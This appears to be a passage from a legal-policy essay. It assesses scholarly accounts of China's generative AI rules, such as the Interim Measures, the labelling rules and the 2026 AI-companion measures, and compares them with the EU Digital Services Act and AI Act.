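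The claim about coordination is weaker. Articles 5 and 6 of the Interim Measures encourage companies, universities and government bodies to share training data and computing power. Zhang mentions that Beijing had released 59 datasets from 26 organisations by late August 2023, and that at least 17 city governments promised start-ups computing vouchers in 2024. But Beijing had announced its data policy in May 2023, before the Measures were final, and Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed AI laws in 2022. The Measures may only have endorsed what local governments were already doing. Zhang concedes that rules labelled "interim" are a less reliable signal in the long term.

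Zhang also argues that the public gets little protection. The Interim Measures, for instance, forbid infringing intellectual property but do not explain what counts as infringement when a company trains a model. They also exempt much business use. Zhang points out that 11 companies received approval within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, which suggests that the procedure was not a major obstacle for large firms. However, the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders do not know how many companies were waiting or had given up.

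She also cites a November 2023 judgment in which the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image that a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The presiding judge said in an interview that such protection would encourage people to use AI creatively. The remark is good evidence that the court shared the government's aim of growth, but it is little guide to whether courts would protect someone harmed by an AI company.

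Zhang warns that leniency could let harm build up until it is hard to reverse. Officials depend on information from below, but local governments competing for AI investment have little reason to report bad news. Competition also pushes companies to neglect safety, while the security assessments focus on content. She expects the leadership to act forcefully once a danger is obvious, as it did with Covid-19 and the property market, but that may be too late.

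This argument builds on the history in her book *High Wire* (2024). Regulators long left internet companies alone and approved or ignored almost all their mergers. In November 2020, financial regulators published draft rules on online lending, and the next day the authorities suspended the share offering of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. Other agencies joined the crackdown, and over the next two years Chinese technology companies lost more than US$1 trillion in market value. As the economy weakened, the government loosened its control again.

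The CAC expanded its power during the crackdown. Zhang, citing her November 2021 commentary, calls it an "ambitious agency" that had expanded from regulating online content to overseeing share offerings, price discrimination and recommendation algorithms. Its ambition matters for her theory because regulators who gain power by intervening may not wait for a disaster. The growth ministries restrained the CAC in 2023, but they may not always do so.

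### Political caution and public demand

In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same Interim Measures. They think Chinese regulators chose to slow generative AI, mainly for domestic political reasons, and that this gives other countries time to think about their own rules. As evidence, they cite a meeting of the Party's Political Bureau that stressed the risks of AI, and a pattern in which the government tolerates a new internet business until the business pushes too far. Zhang describes much the same pattern but differs from them on whether 2023 belonged to the strict phase or the relaxed one.

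Abiri and Huang also treat liability for a model's output as a sign of caution. That argument no longer holds for accuracy, because the draft was softened. It holds better for illegal content, because a provider cannot use a service agreement to shift all of its responsibility to the user. A company therefore has good reason to make its chatbot refuse any question that might cause political trouble.

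The claim of a deliberate slowdown is harder to defend. It fits the CAC's draft much better than the final text, which promises chips, data and computing power. The later growth in filings suggests that any slowdown was limited, though even more services might have appeared under looser rules. Zhang also overstates her side. She writes in her conclusion that regulators have put development ahead of strict information control, but elsewhere she describes such control as half of the Chinese approach. The testing of chatbots before launch supports the second description.

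Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market* (2025), object to explaining everything by the state's interests. In the usual account, they say, the state helps the economy because growth keeps the Party in power, and improves people's lives because contented people do not rebel. No evidence could count against such an account. The criticism applies to part of Zhang's argument, since she explains both strictness and leniency by the Party's search for legitimacy, but her view is more specific than the one they attack because she also considers rival ministries and company lobbying.

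Chen and Xu analyse government, industry and company documents on protecting minors from addiction and regulating content. They conclude that companies and society help to make the rules and that officials often adapt older tools to AI. China's online anti-addiction system, for example, dates from 2005. Their choice of subjects favours the first conclusion, because parents and the Party can easily agree that children spend too long online. Chen and Xu accept that politically sensitive areas need separate study, so their findings do not show that the public has much influence over what a chatbot may say about the Party.

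### Labelling rules and AI companions

Rules made since 2024 provide a test of Zhang's prediction. On 7 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*. Since September 2025, these rules have required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. They extend a duty that companies had had since January 2023, so they look more like gradual tightening than a sudden reversal.

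The measures on human-like AI services, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, are a more serious challenge to her argument. They cover chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, such as an artificial friend, but not customer service or work assistants. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, warn those who show signs of dependence and intervene in a crisis, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The rules also ban virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

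These duties give users real protection, which Zhang found mostly missing in 2023. They also seem to have burdened companies. Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the biggest Chinese AI services, had recently suspended their AI agent features. Xinhua did not say the new rules were the reason, but the timing suggests they were. Only one of the 133 services that completed generative AI filing in September and October 2026 offered human-like interaction.

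The planning commission and the industry ministry joined the CAC in issuing the measures. Zhang had treated these two as a counterweight to the CAC in 2023, but their involvement evidently does not guarantee lenient rules. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) describes provisions that nonetheless support industry by encouraging companies to develop AI companions for elderly people and to test products in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing environment. The list of banned content still begins with threats to national security and the socialist system.

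Chen and Xu's theory explains the companion rules fairly well. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Officials responded with reminders and limits similar to those they had long used against gaming addiction. They acted before the harm became a national crisis and targeted one product instead of the whole industry, though Zhang could reply that they acted only once the harm was visible.

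Companies kept completing filings in growing numbers during the CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications, so that campaign did not repeat 2020 either. So far, regulators have tightened the rules gradually, without the sharp swing that Zhang's history would suggest. Her warning about accidents is harder to test, because it concerns dangers that officials may not notice in time. In September 2026 the standards committee behind the 2024 requirements released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers a range of AI risks. But as Morrison Foerster explains, the framework only recommends measures, whereas the content tests are mandatory for a company that wants to launch a public chatbot.

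## Comparison with the European Union

The EU regulates the same technologies mainly through two laws. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, including how they recommend content. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The HKU scholars compare Chinese and EU law only on some points, so where no author is named, the comparison comes directly from the legal texts.

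The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, but the AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, the labelling duties and most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that scores borrowers or job applicants, were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. It also proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output. The original dates for these two groups therefore need checking against the amended text.

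| | Mainland China | European Union | EU duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User choice** | Recommendation Provisions, Article 17 | Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Apply |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Recommendation Provisions, Articles 24, 27 and 28 | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40 | Apply |
| **Labelling** | Deep Synthesis Provisions; 2025 labelling rules | AI Act, Article 50 | Apply to new generators; the date for older ones depends on the amendment |
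| **Before launch** | Interim Measures, Article 17, and generative AI filing | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Apply, but models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

### Turning off personalised feeds

In China, Article 17 of the Recommendation Provisions requires any covered service to offer users an option that isn't personalized, such as a video feed that ignores what they have watched before, or let them switch recommendations off. In the EU, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires at least one option without profiling, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Users of a smaller European app may have no such choice. Article 27 requires platforms to show users any options that exist but doesn't require them to create any, and it exempts small companies.

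The EU requires platforms to explain their recommendations more fully than China does. Under Article 27, a platform's terms must state the main criteria behind its recommendations and why some count more than others. China's Article 16 requires only the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Douyin's 2022 registry entry listed signals without their weights, so it would probably have fallen short of the European rule.

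Sun's main European example fits less well. In *The Right to Know Social Media Algorithms*, Sun cites Article 13 of the draft AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. But those "users" are mostly the organisations that operate them, and the Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary social media feeds. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is much closer to what he wants.

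Sun also prefers his right to know to a right to explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He is unsure whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and notes that it would cover only personal data. A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has made the first objection much weaker. The court held that a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her score. Sun's second objection still holds, since the GDPR does not give the public a right to know how a platform spreads false news.

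### Who can examine the system

A Chinese provider files information about its algorithm with the CAC, which can also inspect the company. The EU involves more parties in oversight. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by changing the recommendation system. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results, though they may remove confidential information.

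Article 40 goes furthest beyond China's filing requirements. Researchers who study these risks and are independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. A platform can object that the data contain trade secrets, but must then propose another way of providing access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Recommendation Provisions give researchers no comparable right.

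Wang Menglu focuses on the audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. She wants China to adopt something similar because auditors get access to data and premises, can ask the company to explain its algorithms, and must recommend specific changes if the company breaks the rules. She describes the Act as regulating "gatekeeper" platforms, a term from a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, but this mistake does not affect her argument. A bigger problem is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor, so copying Article 37 would give China less independent scrutiny than she hopes for.

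France's experience suggests that publicity can help even without fines. In *Regulating Algorithmic Disinformation*, Sun describes how the French regulator first complained that platforms, citing business secrets, had told it little that wasn't already on their websites. A year later, it found that some had provided considerably more information. This is modest evidence, since the regulator also found the quality uneven and called one company's report "particularly poor". Some French senators had argued that platform regulation belonged at EU level. The Digital Services Act has since moved much of it there, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

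China's filing duty covers some services that the EU's strictest rules do not. A small news app in China may have to file because it can influence public opinion, while a European app of the same size does not have to carry out a yearly risk assessment.

### Labelling synthetic content

Mainland China and the EU both combine machine-readable marks with labels for people. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of AI generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that the result is artificial, though the disclosure can be less intrusive for satire, fiction and art. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

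The Chinese rules go further than the EU's by also covering platforms that distribute content, which must check its metadata and warn users if it is, or may be, AI-generated. The hidden label must identify the service that generated the content, which Article 50 does not require. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. These requirements, together with the identity checks in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, make a Chinese deepfake much easier to trace to a person.

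Wang Menglu mentions Article 50 of the EU AI Act among the transparency duties China could learn from. But China had binding labelling rules more than three years before the EU's were due to start, so the EU could also learn from China.

### Before a model reaches the public

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company normally has to satisfy officials who test its answers. The EU's AI Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of some open models are exempt from the first two duties.

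Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. They must test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but do not need permission to launch.

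The two systems therefore address different dangers. Chinese officials concentrate on what a chatbot says, especially about politics, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act mostly concerns what a powerful model could do or help someone do. Sun and Zeng, who compare the Chinese draft with the final text rather than with EU law, describe an exemption for services not offered to the public. Under this exemption, a model sold only to businesses can fall outside the Interim Measures, but the AI Act covers it once it is on the EU market. Both laws exempt most research before launch.

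Zhang's contrast between "cumbersome" EU requirements and China's lax, business-friendly approach, written before the AI Act was final, is hard to accept as it stands. She expects China's approach to give its companies a short-term advantage that shrinks as they expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules. But she also calls China the first and only country to require a licence before generative AI services launch. For a public chatbot, the Chinese procedure is clearly stricter at that stage. Her contrast works better for business software, and for high-risk systems once the EU's duties for them apply.

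Zhang also cites the AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which applies to prohibited uses of AI. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%, still far more than RMB 100,000. She predicted rigorous enforcement because EU officials are often seen as committed to new regulation. The Commission's proposal to delay parts of the Act suggests that officials also worry about the burden on companies.

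### Separate rules or one general law

China has regulated AI one technology at a time, while the EU has a general AI law. The main advantage of the Chinese method is speed. The CAC went from draft to binding rules on generative AI in four months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models while negotiating it.

A general law can cover uses that lawmakers did not think to regulate separately. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and hiring, the kind of decisions that worry Wang Menglu. She recommends the Act's requirements for training data and its public database of high-risk systems, but the Commission wants to delay the part that contains both. She also describes a duty to use complete and error-free data, which the final Act requires only "to the best extent possible". EU lawmakers softened an unrealistic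 duty, much as the CAC did when it dropped the demand for true and accurate output.

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, a January 2025 paper by Wayne Wei Wang and four co-authors, including a technology company's data protection officer, examines China's choice. It shows that, beyond the CAC's three instruments, AI appears in rules on data security and the online protection of children, and in proposals on road traffic and academic degrees. One proposal would let universities revoke the degree of a student who had AI write the thesis.

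Technical standards fill in much of the detail. Most are voluntary, but a company that follows them may be presumed to comply with the law, or at least have useful evidence in court. By October 2024 China had published 11 national, 11 industry and 13 local AI standards, with another 36 in development. The co-authors find that Chinese and EU standards are far more alike than different, because both cover privacy, cybersecurity, risk, ethics and the quality of training data. This conclusion relies too much on the topics the standards share. China's 2024 requirements for generative AI also cover training data, but they make developers filter out political content that is legal in Europe.

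Their case for local experiments is stronger, and self-driving cars are the best example. Beijing and Shanghai wrote rules for road tests, and in 2018 three ministries issued national ones. In 2021 a national standard defined levels of automation, and new rules allowed trials with passengers and freight. Shenzhen then passed China's first comprehensive law on self-driving cars, and national pilots for market access followed. Officials could learn from each stage because the tests took place on particular roads. A chatbot is available everywhere on its first day, so this method may work less well for generative AI. The co-authors themselves say that provincial AI laws mostly repeat existing rules and promote local industry.

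Scholars have proposed two general AI laws. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would strictly control high-risk activities on a "negative list" and allow simpler registration for other activities. A national AI authority would oversee the system. The rival Scholarly Draft of March 2024 would impose extra duties only on "critical AI", such as systems that significantly affect infrastructure or individual rights, and on special fields such as healthcare. If critical AI caused harm, its developer would be presumed at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. For other AI, the victim would have to prove fault.

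Wang and colleagues describe the first draft as centralised and precautionary and the second as flexible and friendly to innovation. The contrast is slightly overstated, since version 2.0 of the Model Law offers tax benefits for spending on safety. Wayne Wei Wang helped to draft the Model Law, but the paper does not argue for adopting it. It recommends starting with guidance from courts and agencies, testing rules locally and passing small laws for urgent problems, while a general law develops gradually. This is sensible while the technology changes so quickly, but it would leave the gaps between rules open for longer, and the co-authors do not make clear when the experiments should end.

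The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. The legislature's own 2024 plan mentioned only preparatory work on AI's "healthy development". In 2025 the State Council adopted this vaguer language and no longer listed a draft law. There was still no official draft in 2026. Zhang had warned that drafting and consultation could take years, and so far she has been right. The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law and the new rules on labels and companions look much like the phased approach, though there is no sign that the paper influenced them.

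### Courts, regulators and the press

Even nearly identical duties can work differently in practice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the Digital Services Act, and in October 2025 a Dutch court ordered the company to let Facebook and Instagram users keep a feed without profiling, instead of returning them to the personalised one whenever they reopened the app. Meta appealed. In China, only a prosecutor's office, a legally recognised consumer body or a group chosen by the CAC can bring a similar case on behalf of many users under the PIPL, so an independent group of critics is unlikely to qualify.

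Legal protection for companies also differs. In the EU, a platform can ask the courts to annul a Commission decision. A Chinese company can sue over a fine, but the court cannot annul the departmental rule behind it. Zhang notes that judicial oversight and long legislative procedures slow European and American regulators, while China's crackdown on technology companies after 2020 moved extremely fast. That speed frightened investors, so weak courts can harm companies as well as users.

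The Digital Services Act requires national regulators to be independent, but the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is a political body. Courts, researchers and hostile journalists can challenge the Commission's decisions, whereas few people in China can openly challenge how the CAC, which is also a Party office, understands a phrase like "national security". Article 34 of the Digital Services Act also refers to "public security", but an EU regulator that used it to suppress criticism of the government would have to defend this in court.

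The press is similarly limited. Sun points out that Article 13 of the Recommendation Provisions bars platforms from distributing news from outlets the state has not approved. Journalists can still influence regulation when the subject is less sensitive. A Chinese magazine's 2020 investigation into delivery riders rushing to meet deadlines set by an algorithm caused much of the outcry that led to Article 20.
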